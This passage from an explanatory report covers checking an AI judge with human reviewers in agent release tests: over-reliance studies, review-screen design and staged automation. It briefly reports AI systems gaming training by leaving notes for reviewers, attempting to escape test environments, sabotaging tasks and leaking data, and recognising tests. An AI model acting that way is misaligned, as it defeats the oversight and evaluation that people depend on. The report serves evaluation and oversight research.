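A reader of the results needs enough information to redo the calculation. Fiedler's checklist for reports covers the estimator, the calibration design, the judge's error rates and the sources of uncertainty. The table adds the sampling details and applies them to the example, assuming that reviewers read all the flags and 300 unflagged transcripts:

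| What to state | In the example |
|---|---|
| What the rate counts | Transcripts with at least one violation of the criterion, out of 10,000 in this run |
| Judge | Model, prompt, settings and flag threshold, all fixed before the run |
| Raw flag rate | 6.6% |
| What people read, and how it was chosen | All 660 flags; 300 of 9,340 unflagged transcripts, chosen at random |
| What they found | 170 violations among the flags; none in the random sample |
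| Violation rate and method | At least 1.7% and, with 95% confidence, at most 2.6%; a count of confirmed flags plus an exact upper bound for the rest |
| Uncertainty included | The random choice of unflagged transcripts, but not reviewers' mistakes |
| Judge's error rates on this target model | Sensitivity at least 65%; specificity about 95% |
| Unresolved transcripts | None; otherwise the number, by severity |
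| Serious violations | A separate description of each one |

If the report compares two target models, it should give the error rates for each and state whether both corrections use the same calibration set. The interval should be for the difference between the models. If both models ran the same tasks, the calculation should keep the two results for each task paired.

Fiedler's last recommendation is to make a weaker claim when the judge's error rates look bad, rather than pick the estimator with the most favorable result. The same applies when the interval is too wide for the decision. If the release limit were 2%, it would fall inside the interval of 1.7% to 2.6%, and the report should state that the test had not shown whether the model met the limit.

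## What happens when people review the judge's work

All these estimates assume that the reviewers' decisions are correct. But reviewers who see the judge's verdict first may agree with it even when it is wrong, and so confirm false flags as violations. In the running example, 170 of the 660 flags are correct. If reviewers confirm all 170 and one in five of the 490 false flags, they will report 268 violations, and the judge's precision will appear to be 41% instead of 26%.

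When a model is wrong, people do worse with its help than they would have done alone. Researchers call this over-reliance. Whether human review improves on the judge depends largely on how often over-reliance occurs and on whether reviewers can judge the flagged outputs correctly.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

The most encouraging result comes from *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind study in which people and a model checked 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini chatbot. The reference labels were the majority view of three raters trained in fact-checking.

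The checking model split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of correctly formatted runs that gave that verdict. The researchers recruited 475 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants.

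| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| Model | 87.7% |
| Model, with its 280 least confident cases going to people | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the model's evidence | 91.3% |

People were less accurate than the model overall but more accurate on the sentences where its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the model was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. The difference is about 30 sentences, which accounts for the whole gain in accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

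The reported gain is probably a little too high, because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result. They acknowledge this as a key limitation. Other thresholds below 74% also gave better results than the model alone, so the gain is unlikely to be only luck.

Even with a good confidence score, most of the model's errors never reached a person. The model got about 236 sentences wrong. People reviewed 280 sentences, which included about 111 of these errors. The model's confidence was high on the other 125.

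### Help with and without a verdict

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the model could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. They divided a pool of Prolific workers into ten groups of about 72. One group worked alone, and each of the others saw a different selection or arrangement of the model's output. The table gives the accuracy of individual people on the 280 uncertain sentences for three of the groups:

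| What people saw | All 280 sentences | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the model's reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The 45% is a calculation from the other figures in its row and the model's accuracy of 60.5%.)

Search results and quotations helped people when the model was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the model's reasoning and verdicts helped more when the model was right, but when it was wrong, people did worse than chance. The model was wrong on about 40% of these sentences, so the harm canceled most of the benefit.

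Showing people only the model's verdict did not cause a statistically significant drop in their accuracy on the sentences the model got wrong. The drop was significant when the screen also showed the model's confidence, or its evidence and reasoning. An explanation can therefore make people less accurate, because it makes a wrong verdict more convincing. This matters for the judge's output format described earlier, which includes both an explanation and a verdict.

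One group saw two outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. This group did not over-rely on the model, but its accuracy was only 64.9%, and the researchers suspect that many people ignored the long text. Search results without selected quotations also made almost no difference, although people who saw them took the longest. Every form of help increased the time people spent on each sentence.

People over-relied on the model's verdicts even though the screen warned them that its output could be misleading. In a further test, Jain and colleagues offered a bonus equal to the hourly rate for at least 80% accuracy, and people who saw the verdicts still over-relied on them. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a study of people correcting AI-generated labels, also found that paying top performers more made no meaningful difference. Annotators with more negative attitudes toward AI were more accurate, mainly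 because they let fewer wrong labels through. Developers can control what reviewers see and when more easily than they can choose reviewers by attitude.

### How practice changed the benefit

The highest figure, 91.3%, needs more caution than the others. Jain and colleagues obtained it in a later round, in which 264 people saw search results and quotations. Anyone from the earlier rounds could take part again, so the comparison with 89.3% was not randomized, and some of the improvement may have come from practice.

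A third round suggests that practice mattered. Individuals working without help scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1% in the first round. When the uncertain sentences went to reviewers in this round, the judge and reviewers together scored 90.3% when the reviewers had no help and 90.5% when they saw search results and quotations. The third round used fewer ratings per sentence, so its totals are not directly comparable with the earlier 91.3%. But the 0.2-point gain between groups working at the same time is much smaller than the two-point gain in the first table. The earlier rise from 67.3% to 73.3%, among less practiced people in separate groups, is better evidence for showing quotations.

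The full output became harmful. In the third round, people who saw the model's reasoning, verdicts and confidence scored 70.0% on the uncertain sentences, compared with 74.1% for those without help. People who had become good at the task had less to gain from the model's conclusions and could still be misled by them. (The more skilled workers may also have been more likely to come back, which would look the same as practice.)

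*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found a similar pattern among doctors. Lists of possible diagnoses from a model improved the accuracy of less experienced physicians but not of specialists. Biased model output greatly reduced the benefit, and having the model reason further did not restore it. Developers should therefore test any form of model assistance on their own reviewers, and test it again after those reviewers have worked for a few months.

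Human review was also expensive. In the 91.3% round, reviewing the 280 sentences took roughly 120 hours of paid work, and the human majority got about 67 more of them right than the model had. That is nearly two hours for each extra correct sentence, and agent transcripts would probably take longer to review because they are far longer than a sentence.

### A larger test on safety tasks

Rishub Jain also led a broader study that had less success. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) used 3,957 items from eight datasets. For some items, the task was to judge whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should carry out an instruction, or whether an agent had behaved suspiciously during a long task. Others covered reasoning, factual and cultural knowledge, fairness, and which of two replies a user had preferred. The study had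 416 raters from Prolific and counted the most common answer among three of them as the human answer.

People and the model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, were about equally accurate but made different mistakes:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

A perfect router would send an item to people whenever they were right and Sonnet was wrong. It would score 65.3% + 12.7%, or 78.0%. A real router also sends people some items that only Sonnet would have gotten right, so:

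gain over the model = share of items where routing to people fixes an error − share where it introduces one

Sending every item to human reviewers would correct the judge's verdict on 12.7% of items and make it wrong on 15.5%, a net loss of 2.8 percentage points. The benefit of human review depends on telling these two groups apart.

The routers that Shi and colleagues tested scored an average of 0.3 points below the better of the model alone and people alone. This average covers 260 configurations, each with one dataset, one confidence measure, one calibration method, and one pairing of a model with a group of people. Routing fell short even though they counted only the policy that did best on the test items in each configuration, which favors routing.

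The result looks slightly better with all the test items pooled. Sonnet alone scored 67.0%, and the best combination of Sonnet and unassisted people scored 68.0%. A perfect router would have scored 79.1%, so the combination achieved about a twelfth of the possible gain.

In many of the missed opportunities, Sonnet was confident but wrong. On unsafe robot tasks, for example, people were right and Sonnet was wrong in 39 cases where Sonnet had given the same answer all five times. The router that compared confidence kept Sonnet's answer in all 39. Across the three datasets on unsafe plans, deception and sabotage, three routing methods each missed about 59% of the corrections that people could have made.

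### Help that reduced the number of corrections

Shi and colleagues also tested two kinds of help. In the first, people saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason. The researchers shuffled the answers and hid Sonnet's confidence so that people would not just pick its top answer. In the second, Gemini 3 Flash split the task into smaller questions, answered the ones it was confident about, and left the rest to the person.

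| Help | Overall human accuracy | Accuracy where the model was wrong, without help | Accuracy where the model was wrong, with help |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 64.5% | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Both kinds of help greatly reduced the number of errors that people corrected. Sonnet made about 1,370 errors. People working alone corrected about 500, and people who saw Sonnet's candidates corrected about 280. A team that looked only at overall accuracy would have missed this. People scored 62.5% overall without help, so the first kind of help would have seemed nearly harmless and the second useful. The gains in overall accuracy came on items where the model was already right.

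People often chose the wrong answer even when the correct one was on the screen. In one conversation, a user asked which statement about eating disorders matched their demographic group, and the assistant chose an answer that assumed the user was male. When the user then asked about their own gender, the assistant wrote that it had no information about it. All three people working alone correctly called this deceptive. Of the three people who saw Sonnet's candidate answers, which included both "deceptive" and "not deceptive", two chose "not deceptive". Across the deception dataset, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong and another candidate was right, people picked the right one only 11% of the time.

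The second kind of help left people little to decide. On the cultural knowledge questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the smaller questions, so most people reviewed its answers instead of working out their own.

Shi and colleagues ran each condition as a separate study and can't establish that they assigned people at random, so some of the difference may come from who took part. The labels were also imperfect. In one agent transcript, people seemed to have over-relied on the model's verdict of "suspicious", but the agent had leaked the data. The label apparently recorded only whether the agent's sabotage had succeeded. Still, over-reliance is the most likely explanation, because the drop in corrections was large and occurred with both kinds of help.

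### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differed in several ways at once:

| | Jain and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Checking one sentence for accuracy | Eight datasets, including deception and agent behavior |
| Main confidence signal | Agreement among up to 50 runs | Stated confidence, or agreement among five runs |
| Routing threshold | Chosen on the test sentences | Fitted on separate items |
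| Best or typical help | Search results and quotations | Candidate or partial answers, made without search |
| People per item | 5.5 on average in the first round | 3 |

The confidence signal was probably the most important difference. In the DeepMind study, the model's accuracy fell steadily with its confidence and human accuracy fell less, so low confidence identified sentences where people had an advantage. In the larger study, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini, so many wrong answers received high confidence. Low confidence also didn't always mean people would do better. When Sonnet's five answers differed, people won most of the disagreements on cultural questions but lost most of them on reasoning puzzles.

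The third study in this series supports that explanation. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, set their thresholds on separate data and tested 952 items from eight sources. Routing raised accuracy from 68.9% for GPT-5-mini alone to 69.3%, a gain of about four items, which is far too few to distinguish from chance. On the deception tasks, the model's confidence was no better than random guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones.

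Search can give people information that the model's own opinion does not contain, such as a quotation from a web page that shows the model's verdict is wrong. A candidate answer with a reason mostly repeats the model's view. The assistants in the larger study could not search, even on factual questions where the model working alone could. Sonnet's candidates lowered human accuracy on one set of factual questions by 26.3 points, so that result is a poor guide to how help with search would affect accuracy. But accuracy also fell from 89.7% to 81.2% on unsafe robot plans, where a web search would have been of little use.

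The three studies differed more in their tasks than in their raters. All three used Prolific workers, although some in the DeepMind study had practiced the same task over several rounds. No one has varied these factors one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown.

The two studies also disagree less than their headline figures suggest. Routing to unassisted people gained 1.6 points in the first study, and the best pooled result in the second was a gain of about one point. The second study is the better guide for developers, because judging whether an agent behaved deceptively is much closer to transcript review than checking a sentence is. Developers should not expect a confidence threshold and an ordinary review queue to correct most of the judge's errors.

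### How review can inflate the judge's score

Reviewers' decisions often become the labels that developers later use to test the judge. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) studied the effects of this practice in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*. They published their hypotheses in advance and recruited 410 annotators from Prolific.

The main task was to label 200 quotations from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. The 20 labels covered subjects such as mistrust of vaccines and advice from family. Five people read each quotation, and a label counted if at least three chose it. One group worked without suggestions, while the others saw GPT-4's suggestions as a list, as a list marked as coming from AI, or as highlighted options on the form.

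GPT-4's suggestions saved no time. People working alone took 54 seconds per quotation, and people with the suggestions took 66 to 79 seconds. The second group also had to rate the suggestions, which may explain some or all of the difference.

The majority of annotators chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had suggested when they couldn't see the suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they could. The label for people who based their decision on data went from four quotations to 19 when annotators saw the list, so an analyst would have reached a different conclusion about why people got vaccinated.

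GPT-4's measured accuracy also rose. Schroeder and colleagues used F1, which combines precision with the share of true labels found and has a maximum of 1. The same GPT-4 output scored 0.47 against labels from people working alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen the model's suggestions.

The task was subjective, so some of the changes may have been improvements. People who saw the judge's suggestions did no worse on simple comprehension checks, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. But a test of the judge needs labels that don't depend on the judge, even when its suggestions are good.

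Agreement between reviewers can be just as misleading. All five annotators agreed on 8% of GPT-4's suggested labels when they worked without the suggestions, and on 38% when the form highlighted them. Reviewers who see the same verdict tend to agree with one another, whether or not it is right.

### Whether experts resist better

Most of the people in these experiments were crowd workers, but the reviewers of a release test may be specialists in security, medicine or law. Experience seems to help, but not enough. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

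| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions were simulated, and nearly a third of the later ones were wrong, so these figures do not predict error rates in a hospital. But the very experienced readers would presumably have rated far more than 45.5% of those mammograms correctly without the suggestions.

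Reviewers may defer to the judge more often when transcripts are long. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a model more often when its output is harder to verify. A reviewer can check a claim about one message in seconds but may have to read the whole transcript to confirm that an agent never did something.

### A review screen based on this evidence

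It is safer for reviewers to decide before they see the judge's verdict. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which participants judged defendants in simulated cases and received support from a supposed AI system either before or after making their own judgment. Incorrect support reduced their accuracy, particularly when it came first.

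For each transcript, the screen could work like this:

1. **Show the evidence.** The reviewer sees the criterion, the transcript and any background, such as the refund policy. The screen highlights the messages that the judge considered relevant, but hides its verdict, severity and explanation.
2. **Record a first decision.** The reviewer chooses a verdict and a severity, cites the messages that support them and writes a one-sentence reason. The tool saves this before showing anything else.
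3. **Show the judge's answer.** The reviewer reads the verdict and explanation and can change the decision, but has to cite a message that justifies the change. The tool keeps both decisions.
4. **Get a second opinion on severe cases.** Another reviewer goes through the same steps without seeing the first reviewer's decision.

In the refund example, the reviewer would see highlights on message 6, where the agent looked up the policy on delivery times, and message 9, where it told the customer about a 30-day limit. The reviewer would have to notice that the delivery policy doesn't support the 30-day limit before the screen showed that the judge had reached the same conclusion.

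Step 3 exists because the judge is sometimes right when the reviewer is wrong. In the DeepMind study, people were right 86% of the time when they saw a correct verdict with its reasoning, and 79.3% of the time when they saw only the evidence. Showing the verdict late might keep some of that benefit while making reviewers less likely to over-rely on the judge, though nobody in these studies tested that combination.

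Developers should use the reviewer's first decision to measure the judge's error rates, because the judge's verdict could not have influenced that decision. They should use the final decision to settle what happened in the transcript. If a reviewer reports a serious violation and then withdraws it after reading the judge's explanation, someone else should look at the case.

A reviewer's first decision isn't blind if the queue contains only flagged transcripts, because the reviewer already knows what the judge concluded. Mixing in the random sample of unflagged transcripts from the previous section solves this. With 660 flagged transcripts and 300 unflagged ones, 31% of the queue would be unflagged.

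The highlights must not reveal whether the judge flagged a transcript, so the judge should cite the most relevant messages in every transcript, including those it passes. Even then, a judge that overlooked a violation will probably highlight the wrong messages, and a reviewer who reads only those will overlook it too. Reviewers should therefore read the unflagged sample in full, without highlights. Some flagged transcripts should also be shown without highlights, so that reviewers can't tell from missing highlights that a transcript was unflagged.

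These features have very different amounts of evidence behind them:

| Feature | Tested? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Blind first decision | Partly | Agudo and colleagues varied the timing of advice, but in simulated court cases. Shi and colleagues list it as an idea to test |
| Evidence before the verdict | Partly | Jain and colleagues tested evidence with no verdict at all, and the benefit disappeared with practice |
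| Unflagged cases mixed in | No | More than half of the model's errors in the DeepMind study were on sentences that no person would have received |
| Recorded reason | No | It lets others check the decision, but may not make it more accurate |
| Second reviewer for severe cases | Indirectly | Majorities beat individuals in the DeepMind study |

Requiring reviewers to give a reason for their decisions takes little effort and helps developers improve the rubric. But it could become a formality, especially if reviewers can paste in the judge's explanation. Asking for the reason before showing that explanation at least prevents copying.

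### Using a second reviewer

Several independent opinions were better than one in most of these experiments. In the 91.3% round of the DeepMind study, individuals were right on 75.1% of the uncertain sentences and the majority on 84.5%. A comparison can therefore be distorted if one group has more people answering each question than the other. Shi and colleagues found that some of their early data had about seven answers per question from unassisted people but only three from assisted people. The unassisted group looked better because more people had voted, which reversed the apparent effect of the help, so they removed the early data.

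A majority vote helps only if most reviewers tend to be right. On the agent transcripts that Xu and colleagues tested, individuals were right 43.8% of the time and the majority 42.2%. When most reviewers miss a hidden act of sabotage, a vote will overrule the one who noticed it. In severe cases, a transcript should therefore go to a more senior expert if even one reviewer finds a violation.

If each reviewer recognized 80% of serious violations and their mistakes were independent, two reviewers would together recognize 96%. In practice the figure will be lower, because a violation that is hard for one person to see is usually hard for another. The earlier queue contained 40 serious flags, so reviewing them all a second time would take another ten hours. That time is reasonable to spend when a miss could change the release decision, but would be hard to justify for minor faults.

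### Testing the screen on the team's own reviewers

Developers can check for over-reliance by comparing how well reviewers do with and without the judge's verdict on cases where the judge is wrong. False flags are easy to find, because the example has 490. Missed violations are rare, so developers would have to add some known ones to the queue. The test needs both kinds of error, because a reviewer who is quick to reject false flags may still trust the judge when it finds nothing wrong.

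To compare two layouts, the developers can randomly assign transcripts to one that shows the verdict from the start or one that hides it until the reviewer's first decision. Experts who haven't seen the judge's output then decide which flags were false. With about 140 false flags per layout, the developers would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop as large as the one in the DeepMind study, from 61.5% to about 45%. The example has more than enough. Detecting a smaller drop, from 80% to 70%, would require about 290 false flags per layout, so the developers would need to combine two release tests.

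## Dividing the work between the model and people

Routing cases by the judge's confidence helped little in most of these experiments, because the judge was often confident and wrong. Developers can also divide the work by kind of decision. The model can judge whether an agent looked up a policy before quoting it, a question that has a checkable answer and comes up thousands of times in a run. The decision to release the agent is made only once and has no reference label, so people can make it themselves.

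### Who should make each decision

People should define what counts as harm. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) gives the example of someone asking for the appropriate dose of a drug. The person means no harm, but a wrong answer could cause an overdose, and a refusal could leave the person guessing. Deciding which is worse requires medical evidence and knowledge of the law and the product's users. A model can suggest harms that the team has overlooked, but clinicians and the company have to decide which ones count. In its guidance on wellbeing evaluations, Anthropic asks evaluators to measure both harmful answers and needless refusals. Testing for only one would reward a model for doing more of the other.

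Experts should write the rubric, but a model can draft the wording and check it for contradictions. Under the same guidance, subject-matter experts should be involved particularly in borderline cases between pass and fail. A rubric is ready when two experts independently grade the same transcripts and reach the same verdicts.

The judge model should do the routine scoring for a criterion once developers have measured its sensitivity and specificity on that criterion and on the current target model. The judge's accuracy varies so much between criteria that a good result on one is weak evidence that it will do well on another.

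Severe cases need a fast response first and a careful one later. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier built after the hacking incidents to detect attempts to escape a test environment. It blocks the action before the tool call runs, which no reviewer could do in time, then ends the task and alerts a person. A person should then use the system logs as well as the transcript to decide what happened and how serious it was. New kinds of case should also go to people, because nobody has measured the judge's error rate on them.

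People who have not seen the judge's verdicts should check its work. A stronger model can point them to suspicious transcripts, but it shouldn't supply the reference labels, because any mistake it shares with the judge would count as a correct verdict.

Somebody who did not build the test should interpret the total. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends asking what an evaluation measured and which claims the measurement supports. Anthropic concedes that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built.

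A review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows how much can depend on this step. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had become too easy to settle the question, so the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all gave the same answer, 17% of all staff could still disagree, and the survey would still measure opinion.

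Named executives should make the release decision. They need the estimated violation rate with its interval, a description of every serious failure and a list of unresolved cases.

### The case for more automation

Reading all 10,000 transcripts in the running example would take people 2,500 hours, and their judgments would get worse as they tired. Reviewers also disagree about the rubric and lose track of what happened hundreds of messages earlier. When Xu and colleagues tested people on agent transcripts, individuals were right less than half the time.

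Anthropic's models practice during training on tasks called environments. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. Automated monitors flagged faulty ones and a person had to rule on each flag, but faults began to appear faster than the company could fix them. Reviewers also dismissed some correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

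Models also do better than people on some tasks. The checking model in the DeepMind study was more accurate than a majority of several people. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception and flattery. They gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to do the same. The agents' best methods beat the researchers', and the agents did no better when they started from human ideas.

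The agents' results are impressive, but public benchmarks already existed for all ten problems, so the agents could try a method, look at the score and try again. In a release test, routine scoring under a validated rubric comes closest to those conditions, while deciding what the rubric should cover is much further from them.

### The case for more human work

A judge and a target model may have the same blind spots, especially if they come from the same company. Anthropic's wellbeing guidance lists a model grading itself or a related model as a common fault in evaluations. A second judge may also share these blind spots. The judge in the running example missed 30 violations. A second judge with the same sensitivity would find 25 or 26 of them if its mistakes were independent of the first judge's, but only six if it repeated 80% of the first judge's misses.

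Some failures also fall outside every rubric. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was leaving notes for a reviewer in its code and answers, even when the task mentioned no reviewer. The company took this as a sign that the model was learning to game its training, and discarded three days of training. Few rubrics would have included a criterion for such notes. People miss unexpected behavior too, particularly when they read only to confirm or reject a flag. Developers should therefore set aside time for experts to read transcripts with no criterion in mind. In the example, five hours would be enough to read 20 transcripts.

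If the refund agent cheats thousands of customers, somebody has to take responsibility and explain why the company released it. The judge's approval isn't a sufficient explanation, because a judge model can't lose its job or answer questions in court. Target models also increasingly identify their situation as a possible test, and neither a judge nor a reviewer can correct this by reading transcripts more carefully.

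Routine scoring seems better suited to automation, and almost everything else to people. Severe flags are difficult because they need human review, but reviewers wrongly dismiss some of them. Anthropic responded by tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. A sensible rule for release tests is to let one reviewer confirm a severe flag but require two to agree before dismissing it.

### Experts still lead in judging research proposals

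Someone has to decide which risks to test before any transcripts can be scored. The closest available evidence on whether models can make this kind of decision comes from the benchmark in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Fable 5 scored 60%, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. No other model tested did clearly better than chance.

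Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, researchers agreed on the better proposal 53% of the time, about as often as expected by chance. Afterwards they agreed 49% of the time, so discussion alone did not help. Agreement reached 68% only when the researcher who supplied the preference reported strong confidence after the discussion, which happened in fewer than a fifth of the comparisons. Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart.

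The human figure of 77% is approximate. For each proposal, it uses a score chosen at random from those of the two researchers who had not discussed the proposal with the person who gave the label. A more usual comparison, using one other researcher's scores for both proposals, gave 83% but covered only 50 of the pairs.

Part of Fable 5's deficit looks fixable. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. The models often focused on how well a proposal answered its question, even though the rubric told them not to. Removing the question from the prompt raised their average accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. More reasoning also helped Fable 5, which scored only 48% at its lowest effort setting.

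With 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The labels also record preferences, and nobody knows which proposals would have led to better research. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each.

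The experts' lead applies to cases that at least one of them found clear. They barely agreed with one another on the rest, and replacing them with a model would not have supplied a right answer. When experts remain divided about which harms to test, a named person should decide and record the reason.

### Reducing human review in stages

A medical pilot shows one way to reduce human work on routine decisions. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. Physicians review decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, then check a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments.

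Before each step, developers should require a low enough error rate as well as a minimum number of cases, because the number of cases matters less than how many mistakes the physicians find in them. If the physicians find no mistakes in the first 100 cases, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3%, and if they still have found none after 500, it is 0.6%. If they find ten mistakes in the first 100, the observed rate is already 10%.

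The second example is a randomized trial of breast cancer screening in about 106,000 Swedish women (Gommers et al., 2026, *The Lancet*). In one group, AI software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. Using AI reduced the radiologists' reading by 44% in interim results, but at least one radiologist still read every mammogram.

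Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. The trial also counted cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings, which include those that screening missed. These were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The results are therefore stronger evidence that reading less did no harm than that AI prevented missed cancers. Developers can similarly count failures that appear after release but should have been caught by the test.

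For a routine criterion in a release test, the stages might look like this, with the figures from the running example:

| Stage | What people read | Hours | Test before the next stage | Trigger for reversal |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| 1. People decide, and the judge runs alongside | 2,950 random transcripts | 738 | With 95% confidence, sensitivity is at least 70% and specificity at least 90% | Does not apply |
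| 2. The judge screens | All 660 flags and 1,000 random unflagged transcripts | 415 | At most four violations in the unflagged sample, in two releases running | Eight or more violations in the unflagged sample |
| 3. The judge screens, with a smaller check | All 660 flags and 300 random unflagged transcripts | 240 | None | Four or more violations in the unflagged sample |

The judge in the example would probably pass the first test. Among 2,950 transcripts it would catch about 50 of 59 violations, enough to show with 95% confidence that its sensitivity is above 75%. Moving from the first stage to the third would cut the reading by about two-thirds.

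Developers should work out how often a trigger will fire before they adopt it. At stage 3, a judge that misses 30 violations in the whole run would set off the trigger by bad luck about 2% of the time. A judge that misses 100 would set it off only 40% of the time, and one that misses 300 about 99% of the time. The trigger therefore detects a collapse in the judge's performance much better than a gradual decline. Adding up the results of several releases would help detect a gradual decline.

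A criterion should return to stage 1, whatever the count, if reviewers find a single severe violation among the unflagged transcripts, or if the judge model or the meaning of the criterion changes. The random sample should never fall to zero, because every release brings a new target model.

A fourth stage, in which the judge's flags count as violations without human review, would rarely be worthwhile. Only 26% of the flags in the example are correct. For 90% to be correct at a base rate of 2%, the judge would need a specificity of 99.8%. It would then raise only about 190 flags, which people could read in 47 hours. Skipping human review makes sense only for very common minor faults.

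### What laboratories and outside evaluators report

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, in which testers try to provoke bad behavior. Anthropic admits that its monitoring had a gap before the hacking incidents. It monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards. It had put more effort into monitoring its internal agents.

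Both companies have begun to let outside evaluators work inside them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's task is the closest to checking a judge. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a plan for Transluce staff to spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's evaluations capture behaviors such as deception and manipulation.

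Critics think the access is too narrow. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Von Arx says employees help evaluators find their blind spots. When a model is the first judge, an assessor who sees only transcripts and scores can test that judge but may never learn which tests the developers considered and dropped. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for this work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

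Evaluators' independence also depends on money and on who controls access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models. Companies can also decline testing. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic did so when a British institute wanted to test its latest model. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes safety testing as dependent on voluntary cooperation.

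Even a good outside evaluation may change little. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. It counted 179 findings of significant risk, and for 154 of them (86%) it found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. Companies may have fixed some of these problems without saying so publicly, so the share they ignored is probably below 86%.

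Outside evaluators are therefore most useful as a check on the developers' evidence. They can draw their own random sample of transcripts, label it without seeing the judge's verdicts and publish what they find, but they can't take over the release decision. UK AISI has said the science is too young for an outside evaluation to certify that a system is safe. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that evaluators do not reduce the company's accountability: "The safety of our models remains our responsibility."

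### An allocation for the refund agent

The table assumes a release test of 10,000 transcripts with the judge at stage 3. The people listed would spend about 280 hours reading transcripts.

| Decision | What the model or code does | What people do | Evidence they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defining harm | Suggests possible failures from early transcripts | The head of customer service and a consumer lawyer decide, and record their reasons | The law, past complaints, and examples of both wrongful refunds and wrongful refusals |
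| Writing the rubric | Drafts wording and looks for contradictions | Two experts revise it and separately grade the same 50 transcripts (25 hours in total) | The same pass/fail verdicts, including on borderline cases |
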